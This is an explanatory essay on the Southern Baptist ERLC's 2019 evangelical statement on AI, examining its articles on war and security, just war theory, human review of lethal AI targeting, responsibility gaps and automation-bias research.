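# The Southern Baptist ERLC's 2019 AI statement on war, security and public policy

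## What is the ERLC's AI statement, and what authority does it have?

*Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019) is a short declaration on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which handles public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), released it in Washington on 11 April 2019 with the signatures of nearly seventy evangelical pastors, professors and other leaders. Its 12 articles cover topics including medicine, sexuality, work and privacy. Articles 9 (security), 10 (war) and 11 (public policy) concern the power of governments. These three depend on Articles 1 and 3, which set out what the signers believe human beings and machines are.

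### A church body with an office in Washington

The SBC had 12.3 million members in 46,608 congregations in 2025 (Earls, 2026, *Southern Baptists see attendance and baptism gains amid membership declines*). It remains the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, although Smith (2026) reported in *Southern Baptist membership sank last year to its lowest level since 1973* that it has been shrinking. It has no bishops, and local churches run their own affairs. They elect delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting that votes on the denomination's business.

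Those messengers also elect the trustees who govern the ERLC. The commission began in 1947 as the Christian Life Commission and took its present name in 1997, according to The Baptist Paper's *About the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission* (2025). Churches pay for it through a common fund, the Cooperative Program. Under a ministry statement that the SBC approved in 1997, the ERLC helps churches apply Christian principles to public policy, promotes religious liberty, and represents Southern Baptists to public officials. It has a Washington office for that last task. The SBC has no bishops who could speak for it to Congress by virtue of their rank, so it gave the job to the ERLC, whose staff press legislators, the White House and regulators on matters such as abortion and religious freedom.

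Some Southern Baptists doubt that the ERLC's positions reflect what members believe, and some would rather spend the money on missions. In June 2025, messengers rejected a motion to abolish it by 3,744 to 2,819 (Rash, 2025, *Three major motions defeated at #SBC25*). Abolition would have needed a majority at two successive meetings (Baptist Courier, 2025, *ERLC Survives, Constitutional Amendment Fails as Messengers Submit 28 Motions*). Willy Rice, the pastor who brought the motion, was elected SBC president a year later with 57% of the vote (Smietana, 2026, *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president*). Evan Lenow has been the ERLC's president since 1 June 2026 (McWhorter, 2026, *ERLC introduces new president during report to messengers in Orlando*).

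### How the ERLC wrote the statement

The statement grew out of a 2018 dispute over Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department system that used AI to sort through drone video and pick out possible targets. After employees protested, Google gave up the contract and then published principles for its own AI research. Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the statement project under Russell Moore, the commission's president at the time. In a launch essay for the ERLC, Thacker argued that Google's principles and its later trouble over an ethics board revealed "a lack of moral clarity", and that Christians should take their framework from scripture instead of from companies or governments. He gave the same account in 2019 to Family Policy Matters, an interview programme, and added China's use of facial recognition against Uyghur Muslims as an example of the abuses the drafters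 had in mind.

So the ERLC considered military AI and state surveillance from the start. To write the text, it gathered people from medicine, law, foreign policy, theology, ethics, business and technology. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that Thacker developed the five-page document with their help.

The launch panel also leaned towards security. Moore and Thacker, who moderated, sat with Megan Riess, a national security expert, and Mark Tooley, president of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, which holds a yearly conference on Christianity and national security. *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) quotes Moore's warning at the launch about "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms". The mood was otherwise hopeful. Thacker called the text "not a fearful document",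 and Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who favours letting inventors work without prior permission, praised its aim of calming fears about technology.

Each of the 12 articles contains an affirmation ("We affirm"), a denial ("We deny") and a list of Bible passages. This format lets the signers approve of a technology and limit its use in the same article. In Article 9, for example, they accept AI in policing but condemn its use to suppress free expression.

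### Who signed, and for whom

Counts of the first signers differ slightly. The ERLC gave the number as more than 60 in an explainer published with the statement, Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) as about 65, and Strode as nearly 70. The list that circulated with the text has 68 names, including six ERLC staff and fellows. Most of the rest are pastors, seminary professors and heads of Christian organisations, and a fair number come from outside the SBC, including Jim Daly of Focus on the Family and Richard Mouw of Fuller Theological Seminary.

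Two of the signers have written extensively on the ethics of war. Daniel Heimbach, a professor of Christian ethics at Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary, served on the White House staff of George H. W. Bush and later wrote an essay on Bush's use of just war doctrine, a body of thought on when and how war may be fought, in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Baptist Press' *Prof pens 'just war' essay for George H.W. Bush academic series*. Paul D. Miller was a research fellow of the ERLC then and later. His biography in Public Discourse, an online journal, lists service in the US Army, the CIA and the National Security Council staff, a Georgetown professorship, and a book called *Just War and Ordered Liberty*. Miller has since lectured on when war is just at the conference of Tooley's institute, as Diddams (2024) notes in *Paul Miller on When is War Just, What Does Justice Require?*. Andrew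 T. Walker also signed, as the ERLC's senior fellow in Christian ethics, but that general post is not evidence that he specializes in war. None of the reporters at the launch named the drafter of Article 10, so crediting it to Heimbach or Miller would be a guess.

The signatures formally commit only the people who signed. The ERLC notes on the list that it gives titles and institutions for identification only, and that they do not necessarily imply the institution's endorsement. This applies to Amazon, where the signer Tripp Parker worked as a manager, and to the SBC itself. J. D. Greear, the SBC's president in 2019, and Ronnie Floyd, head of its Executive Committee, both signed, which shows that the denomination's leaders were comfortable with the text. They could not adopt it for the denomination, because only the messengers can do that, and they never voted on it.

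The ERLC's job is to promote positions that the convention has adopted, together with the SBC's confession of faith, the Baptist Faith and Message 2000. The convention has not voted to adopt the AI statement, and a Southern Baptist pastor can disagree with Article 10 without breaking any rule. Messengers passed their own AI resolution in 2023, but even a resolution expresses only the view of those present and does not bind any church.

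The ERLC still backs the statement, which has the influence of an early and widely read position paper. In its 2025 guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*, the commission reprints the full text as an appendix and calls it "the first faith-based statement" on AI ethics. Thacker had made a narrower claim in the ERLC's *Nine months later*, an assessment of how the text had fared, where he called it the first set of such principles from a Protestant group. The same piece reports that major media outlets had mentioned the statement more than 80 times and that professors, some at secular universities, had put it on their reading lists.

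### Two premises about people and machines

The signers begin from the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his image. In Article 1 they affirm that every person has equal worth, dignity and moral agency (the capacity to make moral choices and be answerable for them), and that this sets people apart from the rest of creation. They deny that anyone should assign technology "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency".

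In the launch essay, Thacker argues that people have unusual capacities, including high-level reason, but that their worth comes from "the status and role that God gave humanity in creation", not from those capacities. On this view, a machine could match people at every task and still lack that status.

This works better for worth than for agency. Worth can plausibly be something God confers. Agency looks more like an ability, which a thing has or lacks because of how it works. The signers call it a "capacity" in Article 3. To rule it out for machines, they need the further claim that no machine could ever have this ability, which they state without arguing for it.

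In Article 3, the signers affirm that people may use AI to inform their moral decisions, because it excels at processing data and often "mimics or exceeds human ability". They deny that humans "can or should" cede moral accountability to "any form of AI that will ever be created". If people cannot cede accountability, an officer or programmer who leaves a decision to a machine is still responsible for the result, whatever they intended. "Should" adds that it is wrong to try, or to behave as though the machine had taken the blame away. The signers' reason is that God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

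The reasoning in Article 3 does not depend on how capable AI was in 2019. The article covers any AI "that will ever be created," and in Article 12 the signers predict AI that will "far surpass many human abilities" while denying that it will ever equal people in worth. Thacker confirmed nine months later that the drafters wanted a document "more timeless" than one made for a particular cultural moment, and that they were considering advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do many or all of the intellectual tasks a human can. The great advances in AI since 2019 therefore neither support nor undermine Article 3. A reader who thinks that moral agency consists in understanding reasons and acting on them can regard machine agency as an open question, and the article offers only theological grounds for ruling it out.

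In the explainer they released with the statement, the ERLC's staff described self-driving cars as a type of "artificial moral agent", though the signers say no technology can be a moral agent. The staff probably took the phrase from the academic field of machine ethics and had not changed their minds, since they left it to humans in the same explainer to decide how such a car should behave in a crash.

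### The early critics

The first outside commenters were friendly but had reservations. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today (whose editor in chief, Mark Galli, had signed the statement) that it was a "pioneering move" but weaker on the practical problems of cutting-edge technology than on theology. Parker, who had reviewed the text before publication and signed it, found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wished it were more theologically and technologically diverse.

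S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who uses AI in medical research at Washington University in St. Louis, was harsher. *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, Swamidass's op-ed printed in the Wall Street Journal on 10 May 2019, called the statement "disappointing". Swamidass compared it with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a founding text of modern evangelicalism, which 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. The ERLC's signers were mostly conservative American Protestants, and Swamidass thought this showed in their "seemingly non-sequitur affirmations of just war and traditional marriage". Almost none of them had expertise in AI. Swamidass also argued that loose wording could do harm. The signers call informed consent "requisite" for the use of personal data, but medical researchers may ethically do without it in many important studies. Swamidass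 would have preferred the statement to list questions instead of convictions.

The remark about just war seems to me the weakest of these, because a project that started from a Pentagon targeting system had good reason to address war. The point about consent is stronger, as the text uses the word and mentions no exceptions.

Thacker's nine-month assessment for the ERLC does not name Swamidass, but it does respond to critics who said the document was not ecumenical enough. Thacker wrote that this was "by design", because the drafters "were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals", much less for all Christians, and wanted to add one voice to a wider conversation. They left some issues out to keep the text concise. This is a fair defence of a position paper, though it fits a little awkwardly with a preamble about what "Evangelical Christians" hold. It also does not address the complaint about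 expertise.

Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, answered that complaint in *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (Mind Matters, 2019). He argued that the signers needed little technical knowledge because they had said almost nothing about the technology. He said their subject was the nature of human beings and machines, on which theologians are entitled to an opinion. This is right about Articles 1 and 3. It is less convincing for the articles on war and security, where the signers recommend particular safeguards and it matters whether those safeguards can work.

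The two also disagreed about what Article 3 permits. Swamidass imagined a self-driving Tesla that must either endanger its passengers by swerving or hit a pedestrian. He worried that the signers would forbid leaving such a choice to software, even though the software might save lives. Bartlett thought this was plainly a misreading. In his view, the people who build the car make the decision ahead of time and remain to blame if it proves wrong, even when they have used large amounts of data to settle the details. The text supports Bartlett on blame, since the signers refuse to hand over accountability. But Swamidass had noticed a real gap, because people can accept all the blame and still let a machine choose, and Article 3 leaves unclear how far they may do so. The signers went further on war, and in Article 10 they require human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out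 or substantially enables.

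## What does the statement require when AI is used in war?

In Article 10, the signers say that love of neighbor and "the principles of just war" should govern any military use of AI. They hope the technology will save lives. They require human "oversight or review" of lethal action and continual review of defence systems by legitimate authorities, and they hold people fully responsible for what those systems do. They deny that anyone can delegate agency or moral culpability in war to AI, or that any nation or group has the right to use it for genocide, terrorism, torture or other war crimes. The article is only about 130 words long and the signers define none of its terms, so most of the meaning has to come from the just war tradition.

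### Where the standard comes from

Christians usually trace the just war tradition to Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa around the year 400. In *Against Faustus*, he defended the wars of Moses against criticism from the Manichaeans, a rival religious movement. He wrote that the real evils in war are such things as "love of violence" and "the lust of power", and that good men may fight to punish them when a lawful authority gives the order. In a letter to Boniface, a Roman general, he gave an early form of the rule of last resort, advising that "war should be waged only as a necessity" and for the sake of peace.

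In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas set out three conditions for a just war in the *Summa Theologiae*. The sovereign must authorise it, since private people can take their grievances to a court. The enemy must deserve attack "on account of some fault". Those who fight must intend to advance good or avoid evil, and a wicked intention can make a war unjust even if it meets the other two conditions. Aquinas supports the ruler's authority by citing Romans 13:4, on the ruler who "beareth not the sword in vain". The ERLC's signers list the same verse under Article 10.

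Aquinas's conditions mostly concern the decision to fight. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, held in *The Second Relectio* that "not every kind and degree of wrong suffices" for war. This is one part of what later writers call proportionality. The other part requires that the harm expected from each attack not be excessive relative to the military gain. *Just War, As It Was and Is*, in First Things, recounts that Christians also identified classes of people whom soldiers could not intentionally harm and weapons too indiscriminate to use.

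Paul Ramsey, a Protestant ethicist at Princeton, gave the best-known explanation of how love of neighbor can govern the use of weapons. Muehlenberg (2025) reprints the passage, from Ramsey's *The Just War* (1968), in *Paul Ramsey, Warfare and the Good Samaritan*. Ramsey starts from Jesus's parable of the Samaritan who helps a man beaten by robbers. He argues that it would also have been a work of love to keep an inn ready for the wounded, or to run a police patrol on the road so that nobody was robbed. It might then be a work of love to defend with arms the society that sends out the patrol. But Ramsey writes that "what justified also limited", so a Christian who fights only to protect the innocent cannot kill other innocent people to get at the enemy.

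Because the enemy is also a neighbor, love permits only as much force as will protect the victim, according to an account of Ramsey's views in Providence (2019), a journal of Christian thought on foreign policy. Love rules out any direct and intended attack on noncombatants, though it can allow harm to them as an unintended side effect of attacking a military target. Ramsey largely left the decision to go to war to statesmen and wrote mainly about how to fight, which is also the emphasis of Article 10.

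### What Southern Baptists mean by just war

Southern Baptist Convention messengers spelled out the criteria five years after the statement, in the resolution *On Just War and the Pursuit of Peace* (2024). The resolution does not mention AI and cannot prove what the signers had in mind in 2019, but it is still the fullest guide to what Southern Baptists mean by the phrase. The table compares its main criteria with Article 10.

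| Criterion | What it demands | Place in Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | An attack on public order, peace or justice to answer | Implicit |
| Right authority | A sovereign government decides to fight | Implicit; "legitimate authorities" appear only as reviewers of AI |
| Right intention | Those who fight seek peace and justice, even for the enemy, and not profit or revenge | Implicit in love of neighbor |
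| Last resort | Leaders try other means first, so far as possible | Implicit |
| Discrimination | Nobody deliberately targets civilians | Explicit in substance: protection of non-combatants, no terrorism |
| Proportionality | Death and destruction stay in scale with the peace and justice at stake | Implicit |

The signers invoke the principles of just war as a whole, so the criteria they leave implicit also apply. A drone that never hit a civilian would still fail the standard if a government used it in a war of conquest.

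The messengers went beyond the usual list by calling war plans that ignore the aftermath "fundamentally unjust" and telling leaders to pursue "order, justice, and conciliation" once the fighting stops. Paul Miller, the signer and former ERLC fellow, uses the same three words in a lecture and credits them to the scholar Eric Patterson. Miller (2025) thinks justice after war is the part of the tradition that most needs emphasis today, but Article 10 doesn't address it.

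The denomination's confession offers less guidance on just war than its officials suggest. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, the ERLC's interim president, Gary Hollingsworth, said that Southern Baptists have historically affirmed just war principles in Article XVI of the Baptist Faith and Message, as Roach (2026) reported in *Southern Baptist Scholars Back Iran Strikes as Morally Justified*. Article XVI never mentions just war. It tells Christians to seek peace with everyone and "do all in their power to put an end to war", and it calls the gospel the true remedy for the war spirit. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Comparison Chart* of the confession's three editions shows that the 1925 text also urged Christians to oppose whatever was likely to provoke war. The 1963 revision dropped that line and added Romans 13:1-7 to the article's list of Bible passages,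 which is the closest the article comes to endorsing the use of force.

In *Article XVI of the Baptist Faith & Message 2000*, the Missouri Baptist commentator Phillips (2023) supplies the just war criteria and calls Jesus "a peacemaker, not a pacifist". That is a common Southern Baptist reading, but a pacifist could affirm every sentence of Article XVI. The 2024 messengers affirmed just war but made some allowance for pacifists by affirming, in the same resolution, that religious objectors should be exempt from conscription.

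### Saving lives, inspecting systems and assigning blame

The signers say only that AI "may" reduce deaths, protect non-combatants and inform better policy. Jason Thacker, who led the project, had made the case more fully in Christianity Today in November 2018, arguing that AI could prevent accidental killings by making long-range missiles and drones more accurate. The evidence available to him was poor. *Drones, Foreign Policy, and Christian Ethics*, an earlier commentary on the ERLC's site, cited a 2011 United Nations report that civilians made up less than 5% of reported casualties from drone strikes. Thacker himself quoted the Pentagon's admission that "no one will ever know" how many innocent people died in the fight against the Islamic State. He also feared that enemies would become "blips on a screen" to the people attacking them. The hope in Article 10 is reasonable, but it depends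 on accurate casualty counts.

The statement requires "legitimate authorities" to continually review all defence-related AI, including its data and decision-making processes. This review examines the system itself, separately from any check on a single attack, and could reveal faults that no operator would see in the field. The signers do not identify the legitimate authorities. As worded, the term would cover a legislature or a court, but also the army that built the system.

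The signers hold "human agents" fully morally responsible for whatever the system does, but they don't specify whether that means the operator, the commander, the programmer or all of them. Christian tradition doesn't settle the question either. Augustine thought a soldier could be innocent even when his king's command to fight was wrong, because "his position makes obedience a duty".

The ban on war crimes adds little for a government that already accepts the laws of war, since genocide and torture are wrong with or without AI. But it makes clear that people are not excused from responsibility for such crimes by delegating them to software. The ban may also cover more than the atrocities it names. The ethicist Justin Hawkins points out in Christianity Today's *Threatening Profound Evil Trivializes That Evil* (2026) that killing soldiers who have surrendered is a crime under the Hague Convention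 of 1907. A commander who knowingly sent out a weapon that could not recognise a surrender would come close to committing that crime.

### "Oversight or review" of a drone strike

The statement's most specific demand is for human oversight or review whenever AI has carried out a lethal action or "substantially enabled" one. If software picks the target and a pilot drops the bomb, AI has substantially enabled the attack, so the rule covers systems like Project Maven as well as weapons that fire on their own. It is much less clear what the oversight or review must involve.

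Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road in a war zone. Its software classifies a passing lorry as a rocket launcher. Three armies could handle the next minute differently, and each could claim to comply with Article 10:

- **Approval:** The drone sends the image to an officer, who looks for civilians nearby and decides whether to attack. It cannot fire without the officer's consent.
- **Supervision:** The drone signals that it will fire in thirty seconds. An officer who is watching six drones at once can stop it. If the officer does nothing, it fires.
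- **Later examination:** The drone fires by itself. The next morning a team studies the video to find out whether the lorry was carrying rockets or drainpipes.

"Oversight" can naturally mean either approval or supervision, and "review" can naturally describe the team's examination the next morning. Article 10 joins the two words with "or", so either is enough. But if people only supervise the drone or examine its actions later, it selects and attacks its target without further human action, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Article 10 therefore does not clearly forbid such weapons.

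Two parts of the text could support a stricter reading. A lethal action must "employ" the review, which could mean that the review has to be part of the action and so come before the shot, but one verb is weak evidence. The denial in Article 10 is a better argument. If choosing whom to kill is an exercise of human agency, and nobody can delegate agency to AI, then perhaps nobody may let the drone choose. But the signers write only that agency and culpability cannot "be delegated", whereas in Article 3 they denied that humans "can or should" cede their moral accountability. Without "should", the denial in Article 10 means that delegation is impossible, but it doesn't prohibit anything. An army could reply that its drone had exercised no agency and that its officers remained to blame. The signers also write of lethal action "conducted" by AI and of "actions taken by the system", so they evidently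 expected machines to carry out some attacks.

Readers have nonetheless taken the text to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots* quotes the oversight sentence and the denial in support of one. Its own argument is that discrimination, or telling a threat from a bystander, requires a moral sense that people have and algorithms do not and cannot have. If that is true, a ban follows from the just war principles that the signers invoke, whatever "review" means. But the signers make no such claim about machines in Article 10, and their hope that AI will protect non-combatants suggests the opposite view.

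Thacker's 2018 essay suggests that he did not intend a ban. He predicted that the Pentagon might stop keeping a human in the decision if adversaries fielded faster weapons, and he concluded that development of these tools "should be pursued", with awareness of the danger. The statement's loose wording may reflect that worry, although nobody involved has said so.

Andrew Walker, another signer, took a firmer line in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026). He accepts AI "assistance" but insists that a human being authorize deadly force. That clearly excludes later examination, and probably supervision too, since an officer who merely doesn't stop a strike has hardly authorized it. Pope Leo XIV is also stricter than Article 10. According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), he teaches that lethal force must remain under "self-aware, responsible human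 control". The signers could have written "approval" in 2019, but they chose much broader wording.

### Does just war language restrain anyone?

Bonnie Kristian, an editor at Christianity Today, doubts that the standard restrains governments much. In the magazine's *This War Shows the Weakness in Just War Theory* (2023), written a month into the war between Israel and Hamas, Kristian grants that the theory is noble and better than having no limits, but calls it "manipulable". Kristian argues that "just cause" and "sufficient care" for civilians are judgment calls and that people judge in favour of their own side, so governments can stretch the rules without breaking them. Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, used the theory to defend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Kristian could not think of one US war in living memory that most American adherents of the theory had called unjust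 at the time.

The Southern Baptist record supports this. In 2003 the messengers declared the Iraq war "a warranted action based upon historic principles of just war". In a 2024 resolution they recalled that verdict without criticism, and also said that a war which fails to consolidate order and justice afterwards is "not a fully just war". They did not apply that test to Iraq, but Miller does and finds the war "imperfectly just".

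Hawkins replies that the abuse of moral concepts "does not invalidate their proper use". This is true, but it does not answer the complaint that the concepts are unusually easy to abuse. Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University, offers evidence against this complaint in Christianity Today's *Just War Theory Is Supposed to Be Frustrating* (2026). East's impression is that Christians who knew the theory mostly judged the Iran war unjustified while it was going on, so the theory "still has teeth". East thinks the theory is meant to make war slower, riskier and less efficient, and that a government may not set it aside to gain an advantage. That would count against using autonomous weapons for their speed, which is one of the main military reasons for having them.

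But the Iran war also shows that people can apply the same criteria and reach different conclusions. Daniel Heimbach, one of the two signers who have written most on the ethics of war, applied them and found the strikes just. He did not think the bombing of an Iranian girls' school broke the rule on noncombatants, since neither country had meant to hit it. Hawkins, who counts at least 175 dead there, cites the school as part of a pattern of disregard for just war principles. East's evidence shows that just war theory can lead believers to oppose their own government's war, but not that it restrains the government.

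Kristian had already argued in Christianity Today's *When AI Goes to War* (2023) that moral norms and Pentagon memos will not restrain military AI, so Congress should pass binding limits. This is a serious objection to Article 10, because when a standard can be stretched, fixed rules have to limit what is allowed, and the signers' main fixed rule is "oversight or review".

### The pacifist objection

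Pacifists reject the standard itself. The theologian Stanley Hauerwas, quoted in Worldview Bulletin's *When Is War Justified?*, calls nonviolence "simply what we are called to be as followers of Jesus". A commentator in Baptist News Global points out that Jesus taught love of enemies and refused to defend himself, which is hard to reconcile even with defensive war. On this view, Article 10 combines two conflicting standards. It cites Matthew 5:44, the command to love one's enemies, and a pacifist would say that killing an enemy more accurately still violates that command.

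Just war thinkers have several answers. Augustine held that turning the other cheek requires "not a bodily action, but an inward disposition", so a soldier can fight without hatred. He and Miller both note that neither Jesus nor John the Baptist told the soldiers they met to leave the army. Miller adds that the Hebrew verb in the sixth commandment means murder or manslaughter, not every kind of killing. These points are weaker than they look, because the argument about the soldiers relies on what Jesus and John did not say, and a soldier's inward disposition does little to comfort the person targeted by a drone.

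Ramsey's answer is better because it takes the command at face value. He says a disciple may turn his own cheek, but Jesus never told anyone to lift up another oppressed man's face for a second blow. A pacifist can respond that there are other ways to protect a victim, and that the Samaritan helped by treating wounds, not by fighting. Ramsey concedes that his retelling of the story is "no proper way to interpret a parable". The remaining dispute is whether love can ever require killing an attacker when nothing else will save the victim, and the signers assume that it can.

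Pacifists can still use the standard. The National Association of Evangelicals, which acknowledges that believers have long differed over force, urges governments to apply just war principles "at a minimum". A Christian who thinks every drone strike is wrong can join one who disagrees in demanding that a person check the target before a missile is fired.

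## Can people bear full responsibility for what an AI weapon does?

In Article 10, the signers say that when a military deploys an AI system, human agents bear "full moral responsibility" for whatever it does. By 2019, philosophers had been arguing for fifteen years about whether this can be true. Some think a learning machine could commit a wrong for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and they call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, the signers cannot close the gap just by declaring that people are responsible.

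### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that it is fair to blame people only for what they could control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. This rule is easy to apply to most machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so answers for the results of normal use. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect.

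A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and uses that record to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover's route also depended on what it had learned on Mars. Neither person could have predicted the accident, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either.

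A society needs to hold someone responsible for a massacre in a way it doesn't for a lost rover. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

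Sparrow finds no one who can be held responsible for an autonomous aircraft's attack in the way a pilot could be. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they built it to make its own choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose its target. This differs from firing long-range artillery, where an officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, because a shell doesn't decide whom to hit. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us to pity, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

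Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

The ERLC's signers share Sparrow's premise that a human being must answer for killing, but they infer that one always will. Sparrow had anticipated this inference, writing that an army can decree that the commander is to blame, but it then risks punishing officers for things they could not control. He thinks this problem arises as machines come to select their targets for reasons that nobody gave them, and not with existing weapons, which he regards as similar to artillery.

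### Answering for the decision to deploy

The most common reply is that the commander did control an important decision, whether to use the weapon at all. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's case. The commander chose to activate the weapon knowing it would then act by itself, so its mistakes were foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular one it made.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute, Filler (2026) compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs. The navy still relieves the captain of command, because a captain is responsible for how the ship runs in their absence. Filler adds that commanders may not use a system if they cannot reasonably foresee its effects where they intend to use it. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but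 in Filler's argument an officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it is likely to do commits an offence by acting recklessly.

This answers Sparrow in most realistic cases, but not all. Suppose a careful commander uses a thoroughly tested weapon with a very low error rate, and it kills a family. The commander is responsible for accepting the risk, but hardly seems as much to blame as someone who aimed at the family. Matthias notes that calling people responsible can mean either that they owe an explanation or that they deserve resentment. Article 10 is easy to defend in the first sense, since a commander can always owe the family an explanation, but "full" is an overstatement in the second. The signers seem to intend the second, because they go on to deny that anyone can delegate "moral culpability". Their appeal to God's judgment in Article 3 does not help, because God could find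 a culprit whom a court would miss, but not if there is none.

Another reply is to divide the responsibility. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to do this. Filler proposes that developers answer for foreseeable design faults, operators for their judgment in the field, commanders for authorising the weapon, and states for the laws that govern it. Article 10 needs a division like this to make clear who its "human agents" are.

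But when many people share responsibility, it can happen that none of them feels responsible. Filler warns that when software splits a killing into data entry, classification, scoring and approval, everyone involved can think of themselves as a technician. Leaders can then treat the machine as a "moral car wash" for their decisions. To prevent this, an army would have to decide who will answer for what before it deploys a system, and keep records that connect every attack to the person who authorised it. The signers ask for continual review of military AI, but not for either of these measures.

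### How well do people check a machine?

Sparrow accepts that the problem would not arise, at least for some time, if a person had to approve every attack. This works only if the person really checks each one. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, but until recently they had little evidence about soldiers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, received advice, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

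In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier images, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

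These results are encouraging for anyone who relies on human oversight, but they come from students earning a little course credit, with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues cannot show that military training made the difference, and they measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether people noticed what the machine had missed. Perhaps more importantly, the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer who receives a list of targets from a machine sees the machine's answer first.

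People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. Both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of all trials counted. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

The amount of checking armies need to do is growing quickly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, let an American unit of twenty people match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In 2026 the US military reportedly used it to attack thousands of targets in Iran. In 2024 its algorithms reportedly recognised a tank only about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

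A human reviewer can miss many of the errors in an AI system's proposed targets. Suppose that software proposes 200 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and that an officer reviews them all, catches five of the errors and approves everything else. The army then attacks 195 targets, 15 of them wrong. The review has reduced the share of mistaken attacks from 10% to just under 8%. The army has complied with Article 10 in every attack, including the 15 mistaken ones the officer signed for.

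The cadets did much better than this officer, so a quarter may be too pessimistic. But much depends on conditions that the officer doesn't control. If a commander allows thirty seconds for each target, most of the fault for the 15 mistakes lies with the commander. A researcher at CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point in a speech at the pope's summer residence. The researcher, who once operated the Aegis system, said that a human in the loop gives us someone to blame, but that we have no right to be pleased about that unless we prepared the person for the job. The researcher called for training, regular exercises and enough time to think, and suggested using AI to speed up the search for evidence without rushing the decision. Article 10 would be a better safeguard if the signers had asked for these things along with "oversight or review".

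### The military case for speed

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but explains why armies want them. Air combat may soon require decisions faster than a human can make them. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, making a drone that depends on the link useless. Once one country fields autonomous weapons, its rivals will have a strong incentive to follow.

Filler reports that American planners have this fear about China, and argues that people can control a weapon in advance by deciding what it may attack and under what conditions. Filler also sees a moral problem with restraint, because a commander who chooses a slower and less accurate method when a better one is available accepts avoidable deaths.

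Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, agrees that democracies cannot leave military AI to their adversaries, but rejects fully autonomous weapons and admits that there is not enough evidence that AI has reduced civilian casualties. The case for speed is strongest when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and much weaker for a list of buildings, because buildings don't move and an officer has time to check the list.

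The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, according to the Brennan Center, does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement. Senior officials must review such weapons before approving them, and may consider it enough that people made the broader decisions about where and how to use them. The directive also requires testing, though the department has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of it.

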